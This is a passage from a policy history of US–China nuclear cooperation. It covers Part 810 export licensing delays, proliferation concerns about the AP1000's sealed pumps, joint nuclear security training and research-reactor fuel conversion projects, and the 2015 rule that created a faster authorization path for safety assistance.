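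More unusually, the new agreement would cover technology transfers, which 123 agreements normally leave to Part 810. Mark Hibbs (2015) explained in *Addressing Risk in Chinese Nuclear Cooperation* that a Chinese organization that misused American know-how would therefore put China in breach of the agreement itself. The governments also planned two lists, updated every year, of approved technologies and approved recipients. A company could send a listed technology to a listed recipient without waiting for a new assurance from Beijing, because one government would only need to notify the other. This could have removed a major cause of delay, but according to Bowen the governments had not put it into practice by the end of 2017.

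Officials also defended the renewal as a way to influence China. Frank Klotz, who ran the Energy Department's nuclear security agency, told Congress that bringing China closer to international standards on safety, security and nonproliferation "involves us interacting with them", Physics Today reported. On this view, commercial contact can spread safety practices, which is one reason a government might accept some risk in a reactor sale.

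### The sealed pumps

A reactor coolant pump pushes water through the core. In many large reactors, a motor outside the pump drives it through a shaft, and the seal around that shaft can leak radioactive water. The AP1000 uses "canned" pumps, which have the motor and pump inside one sealed casing, so the reactor can't lose coolant through a shaft seal. The pumps are also quiet, which makes the technology valuable for submarines.

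Curtiss-Wright originally developed reactor coolant pumps for the American navy's submarines, and the same factory made a scaled-up version for the AP1000, which needs four, according to The Washington Post's *Obama's quiet nuclear deal with China raises proliferation concerns* (2015). Critics of renewing the nuclear cooperation agreement feared that China would use the power-station technology in its submarines.

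In the proliferation assessment that it sent to Congress with the agreement, the Obama administration warned that China was strengthening its military through foreign technology and "greater civil-military integration". It called for close scrutiny of everyone in China who would receive American technology, and noted that some Chinese manufacturers made components for both civil plants and the naval programme. In 2018, the Congressional Research Service wrote that the assessment had specifically raised the possibility that China would use the AP1000's sealed pumps in its naval reactors.

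Some critics believed this had already happened. Senator Robert Menendez, a New Jersey Democrat, said that China had probably adapted the pumps for its missile submarines. American officials declined to comment publicly on the accusation, according to an Associated Press report carried by PBS. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called it "a serious allegation if it is true" in *Nuclear Cooperation with China*. The case for caution does not depend on whether the allegation is true.

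A finished AP1000 pump is probably less useful to a navy than the knowledge of how to make one, because the civil pump is much larger than a naval one. American officials could check whether all four pumps were still at a power station, but they would find it far harder to check whether a factory that had learned to make them was applying the same methods to a smaller pump. This was a practical concern because Sokolski reported that China wanted to manufacture the pumps itself. The military value of manufacturing knowledge also makes safety advice harder to classify, because an engineer who explains why a sealed pump failed may have to explain how the manufacturer built it.

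### How long a licence took

Bowen studied the authorizations in the Energy Department's public reading room from 1983 to 2015. The early records are patchy, but they show a clear change after the 1990s. A specific authorization took about 130 days on average in that decade and close to 400 days in the later years. Companies also found it harder to plan, since requests between 2006 and 2015 commonly took anything from 150 to 550 days, and some took longer. Figures that the Department released under the Freedom of Information Act show how much the destination mattered:

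| Destination | Authorizations, 2007–2015 | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 12 | 193 days |
| China | 18 | 487 days |
| Russia | 6 | 505 days |

In a smaller set of authorizations from 2014 to May 2017, those for China averaged 812 days and the rest 386.

In *Nuclear Commerce* (2014), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, measured how long each stage took for all 89 specific authorizations that the Department granted from 2008 to 2013. The Department's first analysis took a median of 71 days. The review by other agencies, during which the State Department also sought foreign assurances, took 105 days, and the final review, which ended with the Secretary's signature, took 125 days. The Department missed its 30-day target for the first stage in 80 of the 89 cases and its 30-day target for the second stage in 85.

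Waiting for assurances from the Chinese government caused some of the longest delays. In April 2009 the Department asked other agencies to review the export of a computer program that a Chinese university wanted for teaching and research. The State Department agreed in January 2011, about two weeks after the Chinese assurance arrived. That stage took 645 days. For the Emirates, the State Department had agreed on a standard text in 2010, so officials no longer had to negotiate the wording for each application, which probably helps explain why those requests moved faster. The final review explains little of the gap, because its median length was 127 days for China and 100 for the Emirates.

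The Energy Department made the wait worse in about 2005, when the Secretary began approving applications only after the foreign government's letter of assurances had arrived. Before then, the Secretary could approve an application "subject to the receipt of assurances", and officials could finish their review while the foreign government prepared its letter. The company could not start work without the assurances under either system, but under the old one it learned much earlier whether its own government would agree.

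Other delays came from inside the Department. Its lawyers read the Atomic Energy Act as forbidding the Secretary to delegate the decision, so even small amendments needed the Secretary's signature, which Bowen says added weeks or months. GAO found that ten applications had been delayed because the Department's lawyers had concerns about how staff had prepared the paperwork. Deemed exports needed no foreign government assurance, but their median final review took 285 days. Authorization for one engineer from India took 14 months, and he left his job at an American nuclear plant before it arrived.

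### Lost sales and reasons to wait

Industry complained that these delays drove customers to other suppliers. One American exporter told GAO that Chinese clients had advised it not to bid if the work would need a specific authorization. China had alternatives. NEI's *Testimony for the Record* (2015) pointed out that Chinese reactors already included Canadian, French and Russian designs. Bowen cites a law firm's comparison of official time limits for similar decisions: 15 days in South Korea, 25 to 45 days in Russia, 90 days in Japan and nine months in France.

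These were official limits, and actual decisions may have taken longer. The evidence does not show how many sales American companies lost. Westinghouse won the biggest contract of the period under the same licensing law, with the Energy Secretary's personal support. A smaller company selling a computer program or a few months of consulting could not expect such help, and it could lose the whole sale because of a delay of more than a year.

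The US government had reasons to be slow with China. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines oblige members to obtain assurances, and finding out who would really use a technology required some investigation. China also raised particular concerns. It was building reactors in Pakistan that the United States considered inconsistent with the group's rules. Thomas Countryman, the assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation, told the Senate in May 2015 that China still lacked the political commitment and the enforcement staff to control its own exports properly.

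It is hard to tell how much of the delay served these purposes. Bowen found that authorizations for China slowed at least three times when Washington was preparing or renewing a 123 agreement, but he could not establish why. The public records do not show when the United States requested each assurance or when China supplied it, so they do not show how much of the delay was Beijing's fault and how much came from disagreement in Washington about whether to help China.

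GAO found no denials among the applications decided between 2008 and 2013. Officials with doubts may sometimes have left an application pending instead of refusing it, since they then didn't have to defend a refusal. This would have been a poor way to manage risk, because a harmless request could wait as long as a dangerous one.

The Department also checked much less after it granted permission. Officials told GAO that they analysed fewer than 10 percent of exporters' reports in depth and had no method for choosing the riskiest ones. By 2014 the Department had never revoked an authorization or referred a suspected violation of Part 810 to the Justice Department.

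## 2004–2020: joint nuclear security projects

While American companies waited for licences to send reactor technology to China, the two governments worked together to protect nuclear material from thieves and terrorists. American experts demonstrated alarms and measuring instruments in Beijing, helped equip a large training centre there, and worked with Chinese scientists to remove weapons-grade fuel from small research reactors that China had sold abroad. The US government ran most of these projects itself, so it had to control what its own experts shared rather than decide what a company could sell.

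### The peaceful-uses agreement

The main legal framework was an agreement on peaceful uses of nuclear technology between the Energy Department and China's State Development Planning Commission. They signed it in Beijing on 29 June 1998, eleven days after the House created the Cox committee. The text of the 123 agreement of 2015, *Treaties and Other International Acts Series 15-1029*, gives the signing date.

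The U.S. Department of Energy's *Agreement Between the Department of Energy of the United States of America* (1998) covers reactor components, containment design, severe accidents and plant operation, as well as export controls, physical security and accounting for nuclear material. The later security projects avoided power reactor technology because officials chose narrow topics, not because the agreement required it.

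Each project needed the consent of both governments. A joint committee, in which each side had one vote, reviewed proposals. Every joint research project also needed a written arrangement that set its technical scope, costs, liability and schedule. Each side paid its own costs unless both agreed otherwise. Each side could use the technology it received only for peaceful purposes.

The two sides could exchange only information that they had the right to disclose, and they were supposed to distribute the results widely. An annex dealt with commercial rights. If Chinese engineers invented something after hearing an American talk at a seminar, China could claim the rights in every country. If the invention came from joint research, each side got the rights in its own territory. The owner of unpublished information with commercial value could mark it "business-confidential", and the other side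 had to protect it. These clauses protected inventors and companies but gave no guidance on whether information had military value, which each government had to judge under its own laws.

Security work under the agreement began in 2004. That January, Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham and Zhang Huazhu, chairman of the China Atomic Energy Authority, signed a statement of intent to exchange information and train people, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Secretary Abraham and Chairman of China Atomic Energy Authority Agree to Increase* (2004). The statement covered export controls, international safeguards, physical protection, emergency management and the security of radioactive sources.

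Los Alamos staff hoped to bring China's weapons academy back into joint projects. By August 2004 they had drafted a proposal that listed the potential benefits, the risks and ways to reduce them for each possible subject. The academy was more interested in basic science than in security. Hu Side, its former president, told Hecker that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on guarding nuclear material, accounting for it and related tasks.

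The academy took little part in the joint projects because the two governments could not agree on how to describe the exchanges of the 1990s. The Energy Department's laboratories worked mainly with the civilian China Institute of Atomic Energy, and Chinese scientists had instructions not to call the work "lab-to-lab". Working with a civilian partner reduced the risk that American knowledge would reach weapons designers, but the arrangement resulted largely from the political dispute.

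### The demonstration of October 2005

The first large project was a week of demonstrations in Beijing that began on 24 October 2005. Peterson, Therios and colleagues (2015), in *Ten Years of Successful Bilateral Cooperation on Nuclear Safeguards and Security*, describe it as the initial focus of the new collaboration. Many of them worked for the two agencies that ran it.

Before the demonstration, American and Chinese specialists evaluated the physical protection of two facilities at the China Institute of Atomic Energy. They also designed and installed an outdoor test field for intrusion sensors at the institute's safeguards laboratory, according to Pregenzer, and worked together on hardware, software and system design for a storage facility. During the week, experts ran workshops on finding weaknesses in a site's defences and on nondestructive assay, which measures nuclear material from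 the radiation it gives off.

The two governments shared the project's $6 million cost. UPI's *U.S. Works With China On Nuke Security* (2005) put the American equipment at $900,000 and reported that some of the hardware would return to the United States afterwards. Other equipment stayed at the institute. Linton Brooks, who still headed the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, said the aim was not to promote American sales. SecurityInfoWatch's *U.S. Officials Conduct Security Demonstration for Chinese Nuclear Power Industry* (2005) reported that Chinese officials and people from nuclear power plants attended the demonstration.

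The organizers limited the risk by choosing a civilian site and teaching people how to guard and measure nuclear material, not how to make it. Some risk remained because the American experts came from nuclear weapons laboratories and could have accidentally revealed secrets.

The weapons laboratories had helped put on a similar demonstration at the same institute in 1998, and Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu, counted the 2005 event as the second. Brooks, however, told reporters that the 2005 demonstration was the first of its kind in China.

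The next project, before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, was more urgent. The two countries improved security for radioactive sources kept near the venues. Hospitals and factories use these strongly radioactive objects, and terrorists could spread their contents with ordinary explosives in a "dirty bomb". Hecker reports improvements at 11 facilities on eight sites, which together held 7 million curies of radioactivity, and the removal of thousands of sources from 13 sites. Pregenzer, writing in 2011, gives seven sites for the improvements. The peaceful-uses agreement covered this work too, and the main partners were again civilian: the environmental regulator, the atomic energy institute and the China Atomic Energy Authority. But Hecker says the project came about partly through his laboratory's contact with Du Xiangwan, a deputy head of the weapons academy. The separation between civilian and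 military partners was therefore incomplete.

### The Center of Excellence

At the Nuclear Security Summit in Washington in April 2010, President Hu Jintao agreed to create a nuclear security training centre. In January 2011, Energy Secretary Steven Chu and Chen Qiufa, chairman of the China Atomic Energy Authority, signed a memorandum to establish it. The White House's *U.S., China Sign Agreement to Establish Center of Excellence on Nuclear Security* described plans to teach staff how to measure nuclear material, design security systems and respond to an attack.

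Under the U.S. Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*, the Center would cover nuclear security, safeguards, detection, measurement and emergency response. China and the United States would design and fund it together, and China would run it. Before each phase, they would agree in writing on responsibilities and available funding. The United States would pay no Chinese taxes or customs duties on anything it provided.

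The memorandum had three main controls on what the two sides shared:

- They should not exchange classified information or state secrets.
- If one side marked other information as sensitive in writing, the other had to protect it and show it only to people who could demonstrate a need to know.
- Neither side could pass on equipment without the written consent of whoever had provided it.

The equipment was easier to track than the knowledge, as with the AP1000's pumps. The memorandum also described the need to train staff across "China's nuclear complex" and did not limit the Center to civilian employees. Unlike the 1998 agreement, it had no clause on intellectual property and no general promise of peaceful use. These omissions mattered less for a course on guarding a storeroom than they would have for a reactor design.

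China's State Nuclear Security Technology Center, part of the China Atomic Energy Authority, was responsible for building, operating and maintaining the site in Fangshan, about 35 kilometres south-west of central Beijing. The United States supplied security equipment and expertise. Yaegle, Marlow and colleagues (2016), in *An Overview of the Collaboration between the China Atomic Energy Authority*, say that NNSA provided instruments for analysing nuclear material, certified reference samples for checking the instruments, and help with the courses. Some instruments were for destructive analysis, in which a chemist uses up a small sample to measure it precisely.

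Both governments paid for the Center, but their announcements did not give the total cost or each side's share. China-US Focus' *China-U.S. Nuclear Security Center Starts Operation* (2016) called it the largest nuclear project to receive direct funding from both. Sandia National Laboratories' *Chinese nuclear security center opens with help from Sandia Labs* listed four participating American laboratories, Sandia, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Pacific Northwest. Dong's *Nuclear training center on display* (2016) reported that Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz put the number at five. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency also contributed.

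Chinese builders finished the Center in December 2015, a year early, and Moniz attended its opening on 18 March 2016. It had a firing range for guards, laboratories, a dormitory and a mock nuclear processing plant. Sandia advised on the mock plant's protection system and on how to design such systems. Sandia's method starts by identifying what a site needs to protect and what an attacker could do. Engineers then compare how long an attack would take with how long guards would need to stop it. For example, if guards need eight minutes to reach a vault after an alarm, the doors and barriers must delay an intruder for more than eight minutes.

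Like a reactor risk assessment, this knowledge could also help an attacker. Americans and Chinese can reduce that danger by practising together at a mock plant, without revealing the layout of a real one. But the method works just as well for military sites. Pregenzer pointed this out in 2011 and suggested that the two countries might one day use the Center to exchange good practice on protecting nuclear weapons. As with the coded locks, military use was not necessarily a reason to withhold the knowledge.

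### Detecting smuggled material

The two governments signed a separate memorandum in January 2011 to set up a radiation detection training centre for customs officers. The American partner was again the Energy Department, but the Chinese partner was the customs service, which had no reactors or nuclear weapons. The centre is in Qinhuangdao, a port about 300 kilometres east of Beijing (Feder 2011, *US—China nuclear cooperation*).

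It opened in 2012 and also trained foreign officers. In January 2014, for example, 27 people from mainland China, Hong Kong, Macao, Malaysia, Russia and Singapore attended a five-day workshop there, according to WCO Asia Pacific's *Asia Pacific Region Workshop on Radiation Detection Technology*. NNSA also supplied a radiation detection system for Yangshan, a container port near Shanghai, and later handed it to Chinese customs, the security news site CBRNE Central reported.

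Customs officers need to know how to find radioactive material in a container and tell it from harmless cargo, but not how to make it, so it was fairly easy to keep reactor technology out of the lessons. The sensitive part was the detectors' limits, which a smuggler who knew them could exploit.

### New fuel for Chinese research reactors

China had built nine Miniature Neutron Source Reactors, small research reactors that produce neutrons for experiments and training. Four were in China and the others were in Ghana, Iran, Nigeria, Pakistan and Syria. They produce only about 30 kilowatts of heat, but their original fuel was 90 percent uranium-235, which is suitable for weapons. Each held about a kilogram of this uranium, too little for a simple bomb, but many research reactors are on university campuses with weak security.

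In 2009, China and the United States agreed to convert these reactors to low-enriched uranium, which contains less than 20 percent uranium-235 and cannot be used directly in weapons. According to Pomper and Dalnoki-Veress in *The Little Known Success Story of U.S.-China Nuclear Security Cooperation*, the United States would pay $1.7 million and build a facility in China to test the new reactor cores, while China would pay to convert the reactors it had supplied. Argonne National Laboratory (2010) signed an agreement with the China Institute of Atomic Energy that September to carry out the work.

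The engineers could not simply put the same amount of weaker fuel into the reactor, because it would have produced fewer neutrons. They redesigned the fuel rods so that the core could hold much more uranium. Figures for the reactor in Ghana show the difference:

| | Original core | New core |
|---|---|---|
| Share of uranium-235 | 90.2% | 12.5% |
| Uranium-235 | 1.00 kg | 1.36 kg |
| All uranium | 1.11 kg | 10.86 kg |

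The new core held about 36 percent more uranium-235, but the uranium-235 was too diluted with other uranium isotopes to be used directly in a bomb.

The scientists tested the approach on a prototype reactor in Beijing, which began running on the new fuel at full power in early 2016, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2019). They converted the Ghanaian reactor in 2017 and the Nigerian one in 2018. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reported that Ghana sent about a kilogram of weapons-grade fuel back to China. *NNSA Minimization Office Helps Send HEU Back to China From Nigeria* (Leone, 2018) reported that Nigeria returned slightly more than a kilogram.

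By June 2020, the two countries had converted three of the nine reactors, and China had closed two others. The other four, in Shenzhen, Iran, Pakistan and Syria, still used the old fuel. American involvement was politically much harder in Iran, Pakistan and Syria than in Ghana or Nigeria.

This project came closest to sharing reactor technology, since Americans helped to redesign and test a core. The risk was limited because China had designed the reactors, they were too small to make a useful amount of plutonium, and the project was meant to replace weapons-grade fuel with less dangerous fuel. The peaceful-uses agreement also listed "reduced enrichment research reactor fuels" among its subjects.

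### Stanford's workshops with the weapons academy

Stanford University could work with people the government's laboratories could not easily reach. Between 2014 and 2020, its Center for International Security and Cooperation ran a programme whose main Chinese partner was the weapons academy's Center for Strategic Studies. The MacArthur Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation paid for most of it, and a Pentagon-sponsored project at the Naval Postgraduate School supported the first two years. Larry Brandt and Hecker helped to run the programme. Their history of it, *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (2023), describes six workshops held at Stanford's centre at Peking University between June 2014 and October 2019.

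The first two workshops covered smuggling, dirty bombs and nuclear forensics, the laboratory analysis used to work out where nuclear material came from. In August 2016, younger specialists from both countries planned attacks on a fictional city, working out how terrorist groups with different abilities might obtain, move and spread radioactive material. At the next workshop, in December 2017, participants added operational details to some of these plans and compared how well different arrangements of detectors would stop them. The Domestic Nuclear Detection Office, a US government agency, helped organize that workshop. The last two workshops dealt with North Korea, including satellite images of its nuclear sites and ways to verify that it was disarming.

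The organizers knew American officials were worried about losing technology, so they avoided the design of security equipment and concentrated on the threats, what a security system would need to do, and how the two countries might respond together. They reasoned that China could by then build whatever equipment it wanted, so the Americans had more to gain from comparing judgments about threats than from explaining how a detector worked. Using a fictional city also let participants discuss attacks without identifying weaknesses in a real one.

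This approach would be less useful if China lacked the technical skill to act on what it learned. In the 1990s, Chinese specialists needed practical training as well as discussion. By 2014 many no longer needed the training, which made it easier to cooperate usefully on safety without transferring technology.

### Whether the projects needed Part 810 authorization

The government projects probably did not need specific authorization under Part 810. The ban in section 57b applies to a "person", and the Atomic Energy Act's definition of that word excludes the Energy Department, so the Secretary did not have to license the Department's own officials to train Chinese guards. The 1998 agreement and the 2011 memorandum did not waive American export law, since both required each country to follow its own laws.

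The position of the laboratories is less clear because contractors run them. For example, a subsidiary of Lockheed Martin ran Sandia in 2011. However, the laboratories were carrying out the Department's own programmes, mostly under agreements the Department had signed.

Specific authorization was also less likely to be needed because most lessons about fences, alarms and cargo detectors fall outside Part 810. For the redesigned reactor cores, which are the hardest case, the Department's own role is a stronger reason than the subject matter to think that none was needed.

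Stanford is a "person" under the Act, so it could not rely on the Department's exemption. Its workshops mainly covered terrorism and North Korea, not reactor technology. It published the briefings from the June 2016 workshop that it could release. It also held sessions on the risks of civil nuclear power, and Part 810 would have applied to these if anyone had shared unpublished technical details of a reactor.

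These projects are therefore weak evidence about how well licensing works. They show that a government can avoid the long wait for a licence by running the cooperation itself. But unless other agencies review a project, the department that wants it to succeed may also judge its risks.

### What the projects achieved

The research reactor project has the clearest results, because anyone can count the converted reactors and the weapons-grade fuel returned to China. The IAEA also took part, so the evidence does not come only from the two governments.

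Most of the published figures for the Center measure activity. China said that it could train about 2,000 people a year, but that was its capacity, not its attendance. At the opening, the U.S. Department of Energy's *U.S. Energy Secretary Moniz and Chinese Atomic Energy Authority Open New Nuclear* (2016) reported more than 50 earlier training courses and technical exchanges with China. The IAEA's *China's Nuclear Security Technology Centre Supports International Training Efforts* reports that the agency made the Center's operator an official partner for research and training in September 2019. That is a sign of outside confidence in the operator, but it does not measure how well Chinese plants protect their material.

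Almost all the detailed accounts come from people who ran or paid for the projects. They know what happened but have reasons to present it as a success. Their accounts also sometimes disagree about basic facts. Hecker's 2026 history places the Beijing demonstration in May 2005, while news reports from the time and his own 2023 report with Brandt place it in October. A bigger problem is that there is no public, independent comparison of security at Chinese sites before and after the training.

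Brandt and Hecker acknowledge that it is hard to measure the success of a programme meant to build professional relationships. Their evidence of success is good attendance, frequent expressions of support from Chinese colleagues, and the new administrative arrangements those colleagues made to keep the work going when official policy seemed to block it. This suggests that the Chinese participants valued the meetings, but it is not evidence that nuclear material became safer.

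Hecker's belief that security also improved at military sites rests on the assumption that the weapons academy learned from the civilian institute that worked with the Americans. This is plausible, since both organizations had taken part in the 1990s exchanges, but American specialists could not check it.

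## 2015: the rule that gives safety help an easier path

The Energy Department could send its own experts to China without a licence, but an American utility or consulting firm needs permission under Part 810 to help a Chinese plant run safely. For some of this work, the company can use the fast track, a general authorization for which the Secretary of Energy has already made the non-inimicality finding. Unlike most general authorizations, it requires the company to notify the Department in advance and, except in emergencies, to wait for written approval.

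The current version comes from the rule the Department of Energy published on 23 February 2015. In the preamble, the Department answered comments from 26 companies and organizations, and its answers show how it distinguished safety help from reactor technology.

### A shortcut that nearly disappeared

In 1993, the Department of Energy added a general authorization to Part 810, which already allowed emergency help. The new authorization covered operational safety work at existing reactors in countries where such work otherwise needed specific authorization. The Department later said the authorization was meant to make reactors safer worldwide, help American firms compete for safety business, and cut paperwork when public safety was at stake. The Department was supposed to approve requests in writing within 30 days.

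In September 2011, six months after the Fukushima accident, the Department proposed to abolish the operational safety authorization and keep only the one for emergencies. The same proposal would have replaced the list of countries that needed specific authorization with a list of countries that did not. Companies would have needed case-by-case permission for many more countries, and could no longer have relied on the operational safety authorization to avoid it. They objected that foreign competitors would do the work instead and that Washington would lose influence over other countries' nuclear programmes.

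The Department gave way in 2013, but it noted that companies had used the fast track "very seldom" in twenty years and complained that many requests had not connected the proposed help to any established safety standard. It also objected to companies that made unsupported claims that a service was safety-related to avoid a full review. The Department gave no figures, and low use could have several causes, such as weak demand for American help or uncertainty about what qualified. Those twenty years are therefore poor evidence about whether the fast track was safe or useful.

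The emergency authorization had a better record. When Japan asked for help at Fukushima, the Department used it promptly so that American companies could respond. But Japan is an ally and is now a generally authorized destination, so a company helping there today would not need the emergency clause. The example shows that the procedure can work quickly, but not that officials would act as quickly for China.

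### What counts as operational safety

The 2015 definition of operational safety keeps the older one's aims of preventing accidents and protecting people, but also requires the reactor to operate in a way that "complies with national standards or requirements or widely-accepted international standards and recommendations". The Department of Energy's *10 CFR Part 810* prints the two versions side by side, and they have no other important differences.

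The Department described the new definition as broader than the old one, but the main change is an extra condition, which seems to narrow it. The condition does give officials something to check, because a company must name the standard that a new procedure would help the operator meet, rather than simply assert that the procedure would make a reactor safer.

This test is less strict than it may sound. International recommendations count as well as binding rules, and the national standards can presumably be China's own, since the Department's 2013 proposal referred to the reactor operator's compliance. The definition restricts the purpose of the help but allows almost any form, including advice, equipment, software, analysis and training.

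A test of purpose would be weak by itself, because the recipient can use the same knowledge for something else. The Department recognized this problem elsewhere in the rule, when companies asked for an exemption for technical information they share in sales talks. It replied that it would consider the content of a transfer, not the intent behind it. For safety help, it considers both, and it also limits which reactors can receive the help and what the advice can cover.

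### The three clauses

The fast track has three clauses, none of which covers enrichment, reprocessing or other especially sensitive technology. They differ in what the company must do before it starts and in what happens if the Department does not respond.

| Help | Before starting | If the Department does not answer |
|---|---|---|
| In a radiological emergency | Notify the Department in writing | The company may start after 48 hours |
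| With operational safety at an existing reactor abroad | Notify the Department and get written approval, normally within 45 days | The company must wait |
| With operational safety at a plant in the United States | Notify the Department by certified mail and get written approval, normally within 45 days | The company must wait |

The emergency clause in the Code of Federal Regulations applies to any safeguarded facility, so it could cover a fuel plant as well as a reactor. The emergency can be current or imminent, but it must pose a significant danger to people outside the site, not only to workers. DOE must also judge that the emergency "cannot be met by other means".

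NEI had asked the Department to delete the condition about other means, arguing that a company should not have to spend the first hours of an accident proving that nobody else could help. The Department kept the condition but added the words "in DOE's assessment", so that its own officials decide. According to the Department of Energy's *Part 810 Frequently Asked Questions*, a company facing an imminent emergency should telephone the Department, and officials can then approve the help orally and arrange the reports afterwards.

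The clause for reactors abroad requires much more paperwork. The company must supply all the information that an application for specific authorization would contain and cite the safety standards that the help will address. The clause still saves time because the company needs only written approval from the Department of Energy, not the interagency review, foreign assurances and Secretary's signature that the Department lists for a specific authorization.

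The company must still report within 30 days of starting and again within 30 days of finishing. The first report must include the usual assurance about passing the technology on. A private contract replaces the letter from the Chinese government that had delayed many specific authorizations. This is much faster, but a Chinese utility's promise to an American company does not bind the Chinese government.

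The 45-day limit is also flexible. If the Department needs longer, perhaps because the request is technically complex, it tells the company and proposes another date. In a dispute over a different deadline, it wrote that a missed deadline could not amount to a finding that an activity was harmless. Yet the emergency clause lets a company proceed if officials do not respond within 48 hours. The difference makes practical sense because delay is the greater danger during an accident. It also suggests that the Department chose to make companies wait in ordinary cases and was not legally required to, since the Secretary had already made the same general finding for both kinds of help.

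The third clause concerns plants in the United States, including ones that companies are still planning or building. Helping an American plant may need export permission because some of the experts who help are foreign. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American industry's own safety body, takes part in "benchmarking", in which teams compare how different plants work. If a Chinese engineer joins a team, the plant may have to show that engineer controlled information. (When the NRC sponsors a foreign delegation's visit, Part 810 does not apply.)

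Utilities and NEI wanted a single clause covering both American and foreign plants, based on the nationality of the people receiving the information. The Department refused. It argued that helping an American plant is not assistance to a foreign one, and that what foreign advisers learn incidentally is not a significant proliferation risk. A Chinese engineer could learn as much on a long visit to an American plant as from Americans visiting a plant in China, so which plant is being helped is only a rough guide to the risk. However, the American plant also benefits from the engineer's visit, and its managers can control what the engineer sees.

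### Which Chinese reactors qualify

The clause for foreign plants covers "existing safeguarded civilian nuclear reactors" in countries that have a safeguards agreement with the IAEA or "an equivalent voluntary offer". The Department of Energy confirms that "voluntary offer" refers to the agreements of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states, so China meets the country requirement.

An individual Chinese reactor may still not qualify, because China's voluntary offer covers only selected facilities. The regulation's wording excludes any reactor that is not under safeguards, however much it needs help. One of the Department's published answers describes a looser test, which requires only an existing reactor in a country with a safeguards agreement or voluntary offer. That would admit every operating civilian reactor in China. But other answers in the same document keep the word "safeguarded",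 so a company would be unwise to rely on the looser test without asking first.

The safeguards condition achieves less in China than in a country without nuclear weapons, where its purpose is obvious. An inspector who counts fuel at a power station cannot tell whether manufacturing knowledge has reached the navy, which was the worry about the AP1000's sealed pumps. The condition may therefore exclude a Chinese plant that needs safety advice without doing much to stop the advice from spreading.

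### Why the fast track excludes new reactors

The Ad Hoc Utility Group, whose members ran 56 American reactors, asked the Department to extend the fast track to new plants in countries such as China. It argued that plants should be designed with the latest safety technology and advice from people who operate reactors.

This is hard to dispute on engineering grounds. A designer can put two emergency pumps in separate rooms so that one flood cannot disable both. An operator who finds them side by side years later must do expensive building work or accept the risk. The AP1000's passive cooling, which needs no such pumps, is part of the basic design, so advice to the operator of an older plant could not have added it.

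The Department replied that giving information during design and construction "constitutes a much higher proliferation risk" and needed its approval. It did not explain why. One plausible reason is that if Americans teach a crew to run a finished reactor within its limits, they only help China run that reactor better, but if they explain to designers why a component has a particular shape, the designers can use the explanation in their next reactor. That reactor may be for export, like the CAP1400, or for a submarine.

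The Department's rule excludes some operating advice as well as design advice. In one of its published examples, an American company wants to teach best operating practices to a foreign company that is still building its reactors. The American company needs specific authorization if the country is not on the general list, even though a lecture on operating practices might contain no more design information before a plant opens than after. This kind of help could be especially valuable in the months before start-up, because new crews form their habits then.

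When the rule took effect in March 2015, China's first four AP1000s were still under construction. The fast track therefore did not cover the Chinese reactors whose design American engineers knew best. Westinghouse had specific authorization to train Chinese staff, but other American companies could not assume it covered their work.

The Department still allowed help for new plants, but this required a specific authorization, which for China took well over a year on average. By then, designers might have already settled the question they wanted advice on. The Department promised to deal with such delays through a separate improvement programme that included electronic applications. In June 2026 it was still working to automate its online licensing system.

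An advantage of the Department's line is that officials can easily check whether a reactor is operating. They would find it much harder to judge whether a conversation about a pump concerned its operation or its design. Excluding all unfinished plants loses some useful safety help, but companies and officials can apply the rule without arguing over every conversation.

### Safety without better performance

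The utilities and the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research organization, also proposed a wider definition of operational safety. The Department rejected it because it would have covered services that improve a reactor's design or efficiency.

Safety and efficiency often depend on the same knowledge. Suppose an American firm supplies software that calculates core temperatures more accurately. The operator can use it to notice trouble sooner. The operator may also discover that the reactor has a larger safety margin than anyone thought, and use some of that margin to produce more power.

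The Department said it excluded efficiency because the authorization was for safety. Its 2013 complaint about unsupported safety claims suggests a better reason. Extra output is worth money, so a supplier has an incentive to describe a performance upgrade as a safety measure if that will get it approved sooner. But the exclusion can also prevent safety improvements, because a plant may be willing to pay for one only if it also earns something from it.

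ERIN Engineering and Research, an American firm, argued that Part 810 should not apply to probabilistic risk assessments because the method was public and neither the work nor the final report taught the client how to design a reactor or run it more efficiently. The Department said it agreed, but it did not exempt the assessments. It put those for existing plants on the fast track, so a company still needs approval before doing one in China. This is consistent with the Department's general view that a private analysis can be controlled even if it uses only public information.

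The Department later added another restriction. People who carry out a risk assessment, or teach others to do so, must not explain design principles or how to redesign the plant, and they must confirm in their report that they did not. If an assessment finds that one stuck valve could disable two cooling lines, the American engineers can tell the operator. They can probably also recommend testing the valve more often and changing the emergency procedure. They need specific authorization to explain how to redesign the pipes. The restriction protects design knowledge, but it may prevent the engineers from giving the operator the help it most wants.

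Several companies also wanted a fast track for ordinary reactor technology, a request the Department left to its improvement programme. Babcock & Wilcox, a reactor supplier, proposed a general authorization for a published list of widely available technologies. The Department declined, partly because the Secretary's findings concerned destinations, not technologies. That was a weak reason, since the fast track for safety help itself depends on a finding about a type of activity.

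### Trusting people instead of destinations

The 2015 rule also introduced the general authorization for screened foreign employees at American nuclear plants. Previously, each employee might have needed a specific authorization.

Besides the confidentiality agreement and the employer's report, the person must work lawfully for an American employer in the United States and have "unescorted access" to an NRC-licensed plant, which lets a worker move around without a guard or guide. Contractors can also qualify, including temporary workers hired for maintenance while a reactor is shut down.

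This authorization depends on trust in a particular person in a particular job. Before granting a worker unescorted access, a plant must conduct a stringent review that includes a criminal records check, a psychological interview, a drug test and a check of past employment. The Department decided that this review and the employer's interest in protecting its secrets provided enough control. A Chinese citizen who passes the review can therefore receive reactor technology that the same employer could not send to a plant in China without specific authorization.

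Industry asked the Department to accept weaker forms of screening. Some companies wanted the authorization to cover people who had passed the check for access to "safeguards information", which is protected security information about nuclear plants. The Department and the NRC concluded that this check was not enough because it required only an FBI criminal records search. NEI also wanted engineers to keep their authorization after they left a licensed plant for another American employer. The Department refused because a person can lose access for many reasons, some of which might matter. If access ends for a worker from a country that needs specific authorization, the company must tell the Department.

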